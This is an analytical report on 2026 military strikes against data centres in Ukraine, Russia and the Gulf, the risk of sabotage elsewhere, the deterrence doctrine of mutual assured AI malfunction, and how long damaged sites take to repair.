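In September 2026, Russia began systematically striking commercial data centres in Ukraine. It had attacked Ukrainian data centres before. A missile destroyed a government backup site in Kyiv in February 2022, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described the 2026 campaign as part of a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" amid battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

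The early strikes did little lasting harm to services. When a strike hit BeMobile, one of the country's largest commercial data centres, its customers had temporary failures and then moved most of their services to reserve sites. Russia's defence ministry announced a second strike on BeMobile on 20 September, after reports that the company had dealt with the consequences of the first.

From 23 September, strikes hit several centres on consecutive days and the effects became much larger. That day's strike disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukraine's digital ministry, quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026) reported that strikes on 24 September damaged equipment belonging to CityHost and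 Crazy Network. Strikes that day also destroyed the data centre that housed the hosting company MiroHost's servers. Crazy Network's customers in Vinnytsia and the Khmelnytskyi region, well outside the capital, also lost their connections because their traffic passed through Kyiv.

A strike on 25 September damaged a data centre of the telecom company Datagroup, but all its services continued from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Strikes on 25 and 26 September hit Cosmonova, which distributes video for broadcasters. The second strike stopped its data centre completely, and the company said the site would not reopen. The channels Novyny.Live and Armiia TV suspended broadcasting, and the video players on the website of Suspilne, the public broadcaster, stopped working.

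Cosmonova's site was probably damaged more heavily, since RTVI reports that the attack destroyed its premises. But Datagroup's customers did not depend on the condition of its building, because their services could run elsewhere.

Parkovyi, another Kyiv data centre, also closed. By 1 October it had suffered critical damage, and its operator said services could not be restored there, according to UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026). The operator had set up customers' data at backup sites in the European Union. RTVI describes Parkovyi as the only Ukrainian data centre with a Tier III certificate from the Uptime Institute. The certificate shows that operators can maintain any part of the power and cooling systems without stopping the computers, but it does not measure resistance to an attack.

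Anatolii Frolenkov of the internet exchange 1-IX told The Kyiv Independent that providers can limit the effect of a strike by duplicating equipment in different places, including abroad. Many have not done so because it is expensive. But he thought it would be extremely difficult to cut off the internet across the whole country.

### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres in four days. On 8 October they caused a fire at Sasovo that affected part of the infrastructure, and the whole site stopped, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026). On 9 October they damaged part of a site in the Kaluga region, which went partly offline. On 11 October they damaged a third site, in Vladimir, and Yandex suspended all operations there. The company told cloud customers that its remaining capacity was unstable and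 advised them to use any other recovery plan they had, as Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026) reported.

Yandex's payment, taxi, food delivery, music and smart-home services all had failures. So did companies that rented its computers or relied on its services, including the online marketplace Wildberries and the supermarket chains Pyaterochka and Magnit. According to Infobae (2026), Yandex's cloud service had more than 64,000 business customers, and people also reported problems in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia.

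The company has since published several figures on its recovery:

| Date | State of recovery |
|---|---|
| 20 October | The main functions of the advertising service work again |
| 23 October | Cloud customers can reach 90.47% of their data |
| 10 November | Cloud customers can reach 97.16%, and the other 2.84% is permanently lost |
| 30 November | Yandex Disk, the file-storage service for individuals, has restored access to 99.99% of its data |

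Yandex blamed the permanent loss on critical equipment damage and on customers who had no backups on its platform, as Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing.

The 2.84% is a share of data, not customers, and reports differ on which data. Meduza describes it as a share of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, whereas The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes. If the figure covers the whole cloud, the share lost at the damaged sites was higher. Yandex has not disclosed how many customers lost data or at which sites, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026).

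Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) summarises the most recent account, a Yandex broadcast on 2 December that explained why Disk did better than the cloud. Disk keeps copies of each file at different sites, so it could supply a file if at least one copy was still accessible. By 30 November Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy was gone. Full access still took weeks because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then rebuild fragments of damaged files.

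Yandex's Disk and cloud services went through the same strikes, but Disk copied data between sites automatically, while the cloud service left backups to its customers. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two services may have had different amounts of equipment in the damaged buildings. But it is the best evidence from any of these attacks that having a separate copy of the data matters more to customers than what happens to the building. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, although customers can turn them off.

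Yandex also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, work that it said normally takes months. Its engineers restored payments and transfers first, and credit products and transaction histories later. The taxi service had drivers take orders by telephone and receive addresses by text message. The service has since prepared three reduced modes for different levels of available computing capacity. In the most restricted mode, the priority is to find a driver and pass on the order.

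Other Russian companies lost less. A drone hit a data centre belonging to the social-media company VK on the night of 18 October, but VK said its services remained available as normal. A strike on 14 October hit a data centre that Sberbank was still building, so it presumably interrupted little computing.

### The supercomputers, and claims of years of delay

Two of Yandex's supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Yandex uses them to train language models and run services such as translation. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to Russia. According to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026), the three ranked 101st, 161st and 134th in the world in June 2026, and they are independent clusters, so Yandex can run each at a different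 site.

On 26 October Yandex announced that the three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had removed them and was installing them at new sites. It gave no restart date. Vedomosti's summary of the December broadcast covers file storage, the cloud, payments and taxis, but not the supercomputers.

*Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (UA.News, 2026) summarises a much bleaker account from the publication T-invariant. According to T-invariant, the sites cooled their servers with outside air, which carried soot into the racks and caused widespread short circuits. Cleaning could take half a year, and replacing lost A100 chips would take years because of sanctions.

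Part of this is plausible. Smoke spread through the outside-air openings in Strasbourg, soot disabled servers in Google's Paris building, and Yandex itself reports critical damage to some equipment. But the claim that the supercomputers lost their chips contradicts Yandex's statement, and neither side has published evidence such as an independent inspection. Yandex has an interest in reporting little damage, and Ukrainian outlets have an interest in reporting a lot. The loss of the chips is therefore unconfirmed, but neither side disputes that the machines stopped.

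The forecast of years of delay depends largely on whether Yandex lost its chips. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on 16 October that the strikes would probably set Russian AI back further because Yandex could not easily replace its A100s. Ten days later, Yandex said it still had them. If that is right, the delay is the time needed to move and restart the clusters, which could be months. Martin expected minimal effect on the global AI race in any case, because Russia was already far behind.

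Unnamed people in the IT market told the newspaper *Kommersant* that replacing other damaged equipment could take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). Infobae instead presents this estimate as an admission by Yandex.

Infobae reports that researchers consulted by the BBC found no evidence for President Zelensky's suggestion that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media. It also reports that his office later explained that he had meant the general mood on social networks.

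### How much was damaged, and how much stopped?

No operator has published the share of a site's equipment that a strike damaged.

| Site | Reported damage | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, UAE | Direct hits on two facilities | Two of three zones, and some services in the third |
| AWS, Bahrain | A strike near one facility, then an unspecified disruption | One zone, then the whole region |
| Datagroup, Kyiv | Some damage | No services, according to the company |
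| Cosmonova, Kyiv | Premises destroyed | The whole site, permanently |
| Parkovyi, Kyiv | Critical damage | The whole site, permanently |
| Yandex, Sasovo | Fire in part of the infrastructure | The whole site |
| Yandex, Kaluga | Damage to part of the infrastructure | Part of the site |
| Yandex, Vladimir | Unspecified damage | The whole site |
| VK | A drone hit | No services, according to the company |

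The shutdown of the whole Sasovo site seems to fit the claim that partial damage can stop a whole facility, but it does not show that the damage was small. "Part of the infrastructure" could mean a single electrical room or most of the site. Yandex may also have stopped undamaged halls as a precaution, or because the fire service told it to. At Kaluga, where the reports also describe partial damage, part of the site kept running.

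The amount of damage in the Gulf is just as uncertain. AWS has not published how many data centres there are in each UAE zone. If there is only one, the strikes disabled only the buildings they hit, but if there are several, two direct hits also stopped many buildings that no drone had touched. The CSIS article, which appeared early in the war, called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive. The permanent loss of data that AWS announced in September is hard to reconcile with moderate damage, at least in the zone that burned. But "unable to restore access" doesn't mean that the fire destroyed every drive, because some may be intact inside a building that is unsafe to enter.

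Better evidence comes from equipment that stopped, or worked badly, for a known reason other than direct damage. In the UAE, the fire department turned off an entire facility and its generators, regardless of whether the servers inside still worked. The third zone had problems on 2 March because of software links to the other two, although AWS described it as otherwise normal. In Bahrain, the first zone lost power after a strike landed outside the facility. If Yandex's account is correct, three undamaged supercomputers stopped because their buildings could no longer keep them running.

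These examples support the general claim that undamaged computers can stop working, but they do not show how often small damage has large effects. Reports of strikes are as biased a sample as reports of accidents, and in wartime the owner of a site that keeps running has an extra reason to keep quiet.

### Which redundancy worked?

Spare equipment within the buildings did little for the sites that stopped. The generators in the UAE could not supply power while the fire department kept them switched off, and a second strike destroyed Cosmonova's building, making the repairs inside it useless.

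Spreading work across zones helped in Bahrain while only one zone was down. AWS moved traffic away from the damaged zone, and many services recovered. However, when Kong's engineers were ready to use the two healthy zones on the afternoon of 2 March, they found that critical AWS services were not responding there. They restored most of Kong's functions that evening.

Bahrain and the UAE each lost two zones, which was more than the design allowed for. In the UAE, the standard recovery plans failed because they rely on the other zones as backups, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A database that needs two of its three copies, like Google's in Paris, would stop after such a loss even if each zone held one copy.

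An attack makes such a double loss far more likely, even if no single strike affects two zones. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of being down on an ordinary day, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are down is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If a military campaign gives each zone a 30% chance of being down, the result is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

That is about 700 times as likely, although each zone is only 30 times as likely to fail. The 30% is illustrative, not an estimate for any real region. In practice, an attacker may deliberately target several sites of the same company, which makes the failures dependent and the result worse.

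Moving to a neighbouring region was also risky. Kong's Middle East service failed on 1 March during the UAE outage. The company then moved it, apparently to Bahrain, where it ran on fewer zones than normal for about three weeks. It failed again when the rest of the Bahrain region went down, and Kong advised customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States. The same war disrupted both AWS regions, even though they were in different countries and had separate buildings and power supplies.

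Keeping copies of data outside the area under attack worked best. MongoDB expected customers whose databases also ran in unaffected regions to see little or no effect. Most AWS customers restored backups or copied accessible data elsewhere. Parkovyi's customers had their data in the European Union, and Ukraine's government also keeps much of its data with foreign cloud companies.

A copy of the data is not enough to run a service, however, and Yandex also needed computing to replace what it had lost. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that the company had moved key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it obtain more, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). Many of its services still failed for days or weeks, so either the reserves were too small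 or too few services could use them.

### Does hosting military work make a data centre a lawful target?

International humanitarian law protects civilian objects from attack. An object loses this protection if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre could meet this test if it processes military information, but not merely because its owner has military contracts elsewhere.

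Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that the Amazon sites supported enemy military and intelligence activities. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the sites did any military work, and unknown whether the strikes had hindered any armed forces. Klonowska and Schmitt give a reason to doubt the Guard's claim in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security, March 2026). In a passage quoted by Georgia Tech, they explain that the United States requires cloud companies to store its government and military data inside the country or on American military bases. Moving such data to Amazon's Gulf sites would need special authorisation, and they knew of none. The rule does not exclude work for other countries' armed forces.

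Shared hardware makes it harder to decide whether a data centre is a lawful target. Cloud companies usually keep military and civilian data on the same machines and separate them with software. Lawfare warns that a party to a conflict could therefore argue that the whole site contributes to military action. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) accepts that commercial data centres supporting military AI may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances. The digital-rights group SMEX holds that data centres should not count as lawful targets. But it also urges governments, operators and tenants to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming lawful targets, which implies that they can lose their protection.

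These positions differ less than they seem to, because a site's status is only the first part of the legal test. Even if a site is a military objective, the attacker must take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Because many services depend on the same facilities, a strike on one building can interrupt banking, payments and communications for people far away. But the rule on excessive harm refers to deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and it is much less clear how to count the loss of an online service.

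The same test applies in Ukraine and Russia. Russia's defence ministry said that Datagroup's centre processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces and that Cosmonova's supported mobile internet and the Starlink satellite service, according to CNews' *Россия наносит удары по украинским ЦОД, украинское ТВ вещает с перебоями* (2026). Zelensky described the strikes on Yandex as a response in kind to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Retaliation alone does not make a civilian site a lawful target, so the legality of those strikes also depends on how the sites were used. Outsiders can rarely check this, because neither cloud companies nor armed forces publish what runs in which building.

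## How serious is the threat of sabotage away from war zones?

Saboteurs outside war zones have mostly damaged power lines, substations and building sites. The best available accounts of 2025 and 2026 contain no case of sabotage keeping a working AI data centre out of service for months. Several assessments still conclude that a capable attacker, especially a state, could do this.

Those accounts are incomplete. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, points out that nobody keeps a comprehensive database of attacks on technology, and that terrorism databases file many of them under broader headings such as "anarchist". Operators also rarely report physical intrusions because no general rule requires it, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

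### What saboteurs have damaged

Lubrano describes most of the European attacks in the table below. The Soufan Center (2025), an American research group, reports the fire in Nepal, and FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* covers the Arizona case.

| Date | Event | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu, Nepal | Internet disruption across the country |
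| 2025 | Anarchists burn power pylons that serve a technology park in Berlin | Tens of thousands of households without power, some for days |
| November 2025 | Anarchists set fire to the building site of an Equinix AI campus in Meudon, France | No outage reported |
| January 2026 | Anarchists attack power cables in Berlin | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power |
| April 2026 | Anarchists use incendiary devices at electrical facilities near Bourges, France, that supply arms factories | No outage reported |
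| June 2026 | A man allegedly causes an explosion at a substation in Arizona that supplies a data centre | About $150,000 of damage, no outage |

The Kathmandu fire had the widest effect on computing, but the site was not an AI data centre and the fire broke out during violent protests about corruption and unemployment. The attackers at Meudon struck before the AI campus opened, so they could delay computing there but not interrupt it.

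The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks on infrastructure since 2011, claimed the January attack in Berlin. It gave the fossil fuel industry and the electricity demand of AI data centres as its reasons. Lubrano does not mention any data centre going offline, which is unsurprising because data centres, unlike households, usually have standby generators.

The Arizona utility said nobody lost power, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say*. The suspect suffered severe burns. Police said in June that they did not know his motive, so the data centre may not have been his target. He faces five felony charges and a trial in March 2027, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026).

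Statistics on attacks are somewhat better for the power grid than for data centres. *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security counted 163 direct physical attacks on the American grid in 2022, 77% more than in 2021. The count includes attacks that had nothing to do with computing.

Plots against data centres also predate the current dispute about AI. In April 2021 the FBI arrested a Texan who allegedly planned to bomb Amazon data centres in Virginia, after one of its undercover employees gave him fake explosives. According to Loudoun Now's *FBI* (2021), he hoped to destroy about 70% of the internet. The attack almost certainly would not have done that, since the internet kept working after the drone strikes on Amazon data centres in 2026.

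### Attacks on people, and by insiders

Some of the recent violence has targeted people. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then went to the company's headquarters with a jug of kerosene. *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, discusses both cases and notes that no court has yet established the allegations.

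That month police in California also arrested a man on suspicion of threatening a data-centre developer online, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). By September, local officials around the country were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings, according to Gliha and Freeman's *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (2026). But an arrest at a meeting is weak evidence of a threat. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* mentions one person who was arrested after speaking for a few seconds too long.

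Insiders have better access than any other group, but there is less public evidence about them. The American Security Project warns that employees could damage equipment or halt operations, but names no case in which one physically damaged an AI data centre. It says insider breaches are five times as frequent as those by outsiders, citing IBM's annual study of data breaches. That study covers stolen and exposed data, so the ratio can't be applied to sabotage. *Beyond Misuse* describes two kinds of insider who might turn to sabotage: a worker displaced by automation and an AI researcher with moral objections. It offers these as categories to watch for and does not predict how often violence will occur.

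The American Security Project also writes that protesters have thrown home-made explosives at data-centre equipment. It gives no place or date, and its source is an article about police intelligence reports.

### Warnings from American police

That article is WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* (May 2026). WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where local, state and federal police share intelligence. A New York bureau warned that AI disruption over the next five years could lead to large protests, civil unrest and extremist violence. The label "anti-tech violent extremism" had not appeared in any public FBI or Homeland Security document, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026).

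In December 2025 a fusion centre in Philadelphia warned police that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centres, but acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack any in its area. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, report that the centre's evidence included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*.

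Civil-liberties lawyers object that such reports treat protest and strong opinions as signs of coming violence. Opposition to data centres is also too common to help identify attackers. Tom's Hardware reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre near their homes, which is roughly 190 million adults. Even if 100 of them were planning an attack, that would be one opponent in about two million. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends that analysts look instead for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and steps towards action.

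Online threats are easier to count than plots. The Soufan Center (2026) found that most of the violent rhetoric it surveyed threatened data centres, though local officials were often targets too. It collected hundreds of threatening posts, but these were a small fraction of the wider discussion, according to Counter Extremism Project.

The warnings are having some practical effect. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data-centre operators about physical and digital threats.

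### What surveys of concern measure

In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, 61% of respondents named physical security as a leading threat, up from 40% in 2024. Physical security ranked above ransomware, according to the American Security Project.

These figures measure what professionals worry about, not how often data centres are attacked, so the increase does not mean that attacks rose by half. A manager whose site has never had an intruder can reasonably name physical security as a concern because the site has become more valuable, or because of something in the news. A survey of actual incidents would have to ask each site how many it had in a given year, what damage they did and how long any outage lasted, and it would have to include sites that had none.

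Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn* judges that the immediate risks in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, have so far been much less dramatic than the scenarios in the headlines.

### Gladstone AI's claim about months of downtime

The most alarming assessment is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025), which concluded that relatively cheap sabotage could disable leading AI data centres for months. Harris and Harris founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. They were studying what the United States would need for a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks.

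They spent a year on the research and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centres. In November 2024 they visited a data centre that houses a major cloud company's AI clusters, with former special forces and intelligence personnel who assessed its security. The visitors identified ways to disable important equipment. When the brothers asked the site's head of security how long recovery would take, he said at least six months and possibly a year.

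Harris and Harris removed the methods, the equipment concerned and the name of the site from the public version. They also randomised the length of the gaps so that readers could not guess the missing words. This was a responsible choice, but it leaves outsiders unable to check several things:

- whether the attacks would work, since nobody has published a test
- whether the site is typical, because Harris and Harris themselves found that security varies widely
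- whether the whole site would stop for six months, or part of it could restart sooner
- whether the head of security had allowed for spare parts and priority deliveries, which Harris and Harris say could shorten the delay considerably

Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article for *TIME*, that Harris and Harris also heard of an attempt to disable a similar data centre, which would have shut it down for months if it had succeeded. Their sources were officials and operators, and no name, date or document is public. An independent expert told *TIME* that AI companies are poorly matched against Chinese intelligence services, while OpenAI said that claims about its security appeared outdated. Both were talking about the theft of AI models and other secrets, so neither comment confirms or refutes the sabotage claim.

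Even without the redacted details, it is plausible that sabotaging supporting equipment could disable a data centre. The accidents in Sydney and Strasbourg showed that damage or faults in such equipment can stop servers that still work, and some of it takes a long time to replace. It is harder to judge whether an attacker could cause this damage as easily as Harris and Harris believe. One of the former soldiers said simple, cheap additions would stop the least expensive versions of one attack. Some operators may have made these additions since, but outsiders would not be able to tell.

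### Equipment from rival states

A state might also tamper with equipment before an operator installs it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It concludes that Western AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. Tampering with hardware, including cables, cooling and power systems, is one of three neglected dangers it identifies. The other two, spying on chips through their electrical emissions and stealing finished models, would not stop a data centre from running.

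Harris and Harris go further and claim that most substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. The American Security Project lists circuit boards, optical components and liquid-cooling equipment among the products that American companies buy from China. None of the three assessments documents a case of a manufacturer's hidden device stopping a data centre. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because such a device would be hard to find and whoever controlled it would have good reason to leave it unused until a crisis.

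There is firmer evidence that states break into infrastructure companies' networks. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. According to American Security Project, the FBI identified about 200 affected organisations. CISA believes the purpose is to disrupt these services in a conflict over Taiwan. Data centres depend on all four sectors, but access to these networks does not in itself amount to damage.

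An attack on French supermarkets illustrates what such access can do. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of stores and raised the temperature, forcing the stores to throw away stock, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Data centre cooling also depends on controllers, but the supermarket attack does not show that they are equally exposed.

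China could also do harm by delaying deliveries of replacement parts, without tampering with any equipment. Harris and Harris expect such delays if China comes to see American AI projects as a threat, and IAPS also calls the dependence on Chinese parts a chokepoint. China could easily deny that a delay was deliberate, since customers already wait years for some equipment.

### Sabotage as deterrence

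*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could also keep the peace, while most of these assessments treat sabotage as a danger to prevent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

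Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state builds an AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's, its rivals' survival is in danger, because the state could either lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, through anything from covert interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Since every state can foresee this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider sabotage easy enough that this standoff already exists.

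A simple inequality shows what the argument requires. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project would succeed if left alone, *s* the share of that chance that sabotage would remove, *L* the loss if the project succeeds, and *C* the expected cost of retaliation and escalation. Sabotage is worthwhile for a state if

p × s × L > C

If *p* is 10% and sabotage would halve it, the state gains by acting as long as the expected cost is below 5% of *L*. Deterrence also requires the rival to believe that the state sees it this way. The main objections each concern one of these quantities.

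**Detection (*p*).** A state has to know how close its rival is to dominance in AI. Satellite images can show power lines and cooling equipment, but not a decisive improvement in software. A state may attack a harmless project if it overestimates its rival's progress, and will act too late if it underestimates it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage for this information, and also favour transparency between rivals so that states can tell ordinary AI from a bid for dominance. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, China can watch American projects closely, but deterrence has to work in both directions, and the United States may not see Chinese projects as clearly.

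**Escalation (*C*).** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but warns that it risks military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Ordinary protection therefore conflicts with stability, because securing a data centre against minor sabotage also removes a rival's milder options. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, starting with covert and limited steps. They also want data centres to be far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

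**Dispersed compute (*s*).** Sabotage achieves little if the work can continue elsewhere. The largest American sites together hold only a small part of the world's AI computing power, and copies of a model can survive the loss of a building. *Against racing to AGI* therefore calls it implausible that deterrence could stop progress permanently, though it might delay the most advanced systems. In the example above, sabotage that removed only a tenth of the rival's chance of success would be worthwhile only if its expected cost were below 1% of *L*. A defender of the doctrine can answer that a delay is enough if the others use it to catch up or negotiate, and that the largest training jobs still need many chips with fast connections. That answer weakens as training across several sites improves.

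The wartime strikes of 2026 did not test the doctrine, because neither Iran nor Ukraine justified its strikes as a way to stop a bid for superintelligence.

### Data centres as a measure of national power

*AI Sovereignty* (2026), by researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, describes a similar rivalry without assuming that anyone is close to superintelligence. It compares AI with air power. Combat aircraft need airfields or carriers, which an enemy can find and attack, and AI needs data centres.

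The model follows two competing nations. Each builds up chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and can try to degrade the other's supply of them, either by physical attack or indirectly through cyber operations, economic pressure or information campaigns. Losing any of these resources reduces a nation's AI capability, which *AI Sovereignty* measures in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ calculations per second). According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a standard cabinet in the model has 32 chips and provides 128 petaFLOPS (128 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second). One zettaFLOPS would therefore take about 7,800 cabinets, or 250,000 chips.

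Although its measures have units, the model is qualitative. The researchers mapped which quantities raise or lower others, but have not yet run the map as a numerical simulation. They assumed some of the values and call the measures notional. The model helps explain why a government at war might attack a rival's data centres, and the researchers cite the 2026 strikes as proof that this already happens. The model does not estimate the probability of sabotage in peacetime.

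### How likely is a long outage?

The record suggests that sabotage is unlikely to cause a months-long outage at a given site in a country at peace in any one year. The more sites and years without such an event, the lower the estimated upper limit on the risk. If the yearly chance per site is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* site-years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit for *r* of 3/*n*.

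If 100 large AI data centres had operated for two years without a long outage from sabotage, that would be 200 site-years, and the upper limit on each site's risk would be about 1.5% a year. The number of sites is only an illustration, and unreported incidents would raise the limit. A company with 20 sites, each at that limit, would have a 26% chance of at least one such outage a year. Two years without one therefore cannot rule out a risk that large operators should plan for.

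Minor sabotage is much more likely, particularly against power supplies and building sites. Lubrano expects it to continue at about the recent rate, and a data centre with working backup power should survive most of it.

The calculation is least useful for attacks by states. It assumes that the danger is the same every year and that sites are attacked independently, but a government with access to many networks could leave them alone for a decade and then disrupt several in the same week. Whether it does will depend mainly on whether there is a political crisis, which cannot be predicted from the number of years without an attack.

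## How long does a damaged data centre take to repair?

A head of security told Harris and Harris that he expected his site to need at least six months to recover, and possibly a year. Such estimates depend less on how much is damaged than on which parts the operator has to order. A large transformer can take more than two years to arrive, even if everything else is ready within months.

### The stages of recovery

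Recovery has six stages, some of which can overlap.

| Stage | What has to happen first | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Making the site safe | The fire, flood or attack has to end | Restoring services from backups elsewhere |
| Assessing the damage | The authorities have to allow entry | Ordering equipment that is plainly destroyed |
| Cleaning or replacing computers | Engineers have to inspect them | Repairing the building |
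| Rebuilding power and cooling | New equipment has to arrive, and foundations have to be sound | Cleaning computers off site |
| Testing | Power and cooling have to be complete | Very little |
| Restoring data and restarting | Power and cooling have to pass their tests | Restarting one hall while work continues in another |

Repair estimates made before the second stage are unreliable. AWS first forecast "at least a day" for recovery in the Gulf, but by 30 April its forecast was several months for both the UAE and Bahrain, according to Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

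Operators may be tempted to shorten the testing. Engineers normally test each machine alone and then the whole system, using electric heaters in place of the computers. They also cut the grid supply to check that batteries, generators and pumps take over in the right order. If operators skip this step, the backup systems may first be tested in a real power cut, when liquid-cooled chips can overheat in seconds.

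### How long equipment takes to arrive

An operator repairing an old data centre has to buy electrical equipment from the same factories as the companies building new ones. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, found that many of the supply chains for this equipment are vulnerable. The study examined whether the United States can meet AI's demand for power by 2030, and it covered the equipment needed by data centres that take power from the grid, generate it next door or run without the grid.

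Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) has the most detailed delivery times, given as US averages for the second quarter of 2025. More recent reports show that waits for the largest units have barely shortened. pv magazine USA (2026) cites PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. *The Great Power Up*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives indicative ranges for engines and turbines.

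| Equipment | Time from order to delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average, up to 4 years for some | Wood Mackenzie, pv magazine USA |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 143 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie |
| Smaller three-phase transformers in ground-level cabinets | 46 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie |
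| Generators driven by piston engines | 1–3 years | Foley & Lardner |
| Large turbines | 2–4 years | Foley & Lardner |

These figures change quickly. The wait for smaller three-phase transformers rose from 30 to 46 weeks in a single quarter. Some turbine models are sold out for up to seven years, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* notes that not every transformer order takes more than two years, because the wait varies with the manufacturer, size, voltage and number of units.

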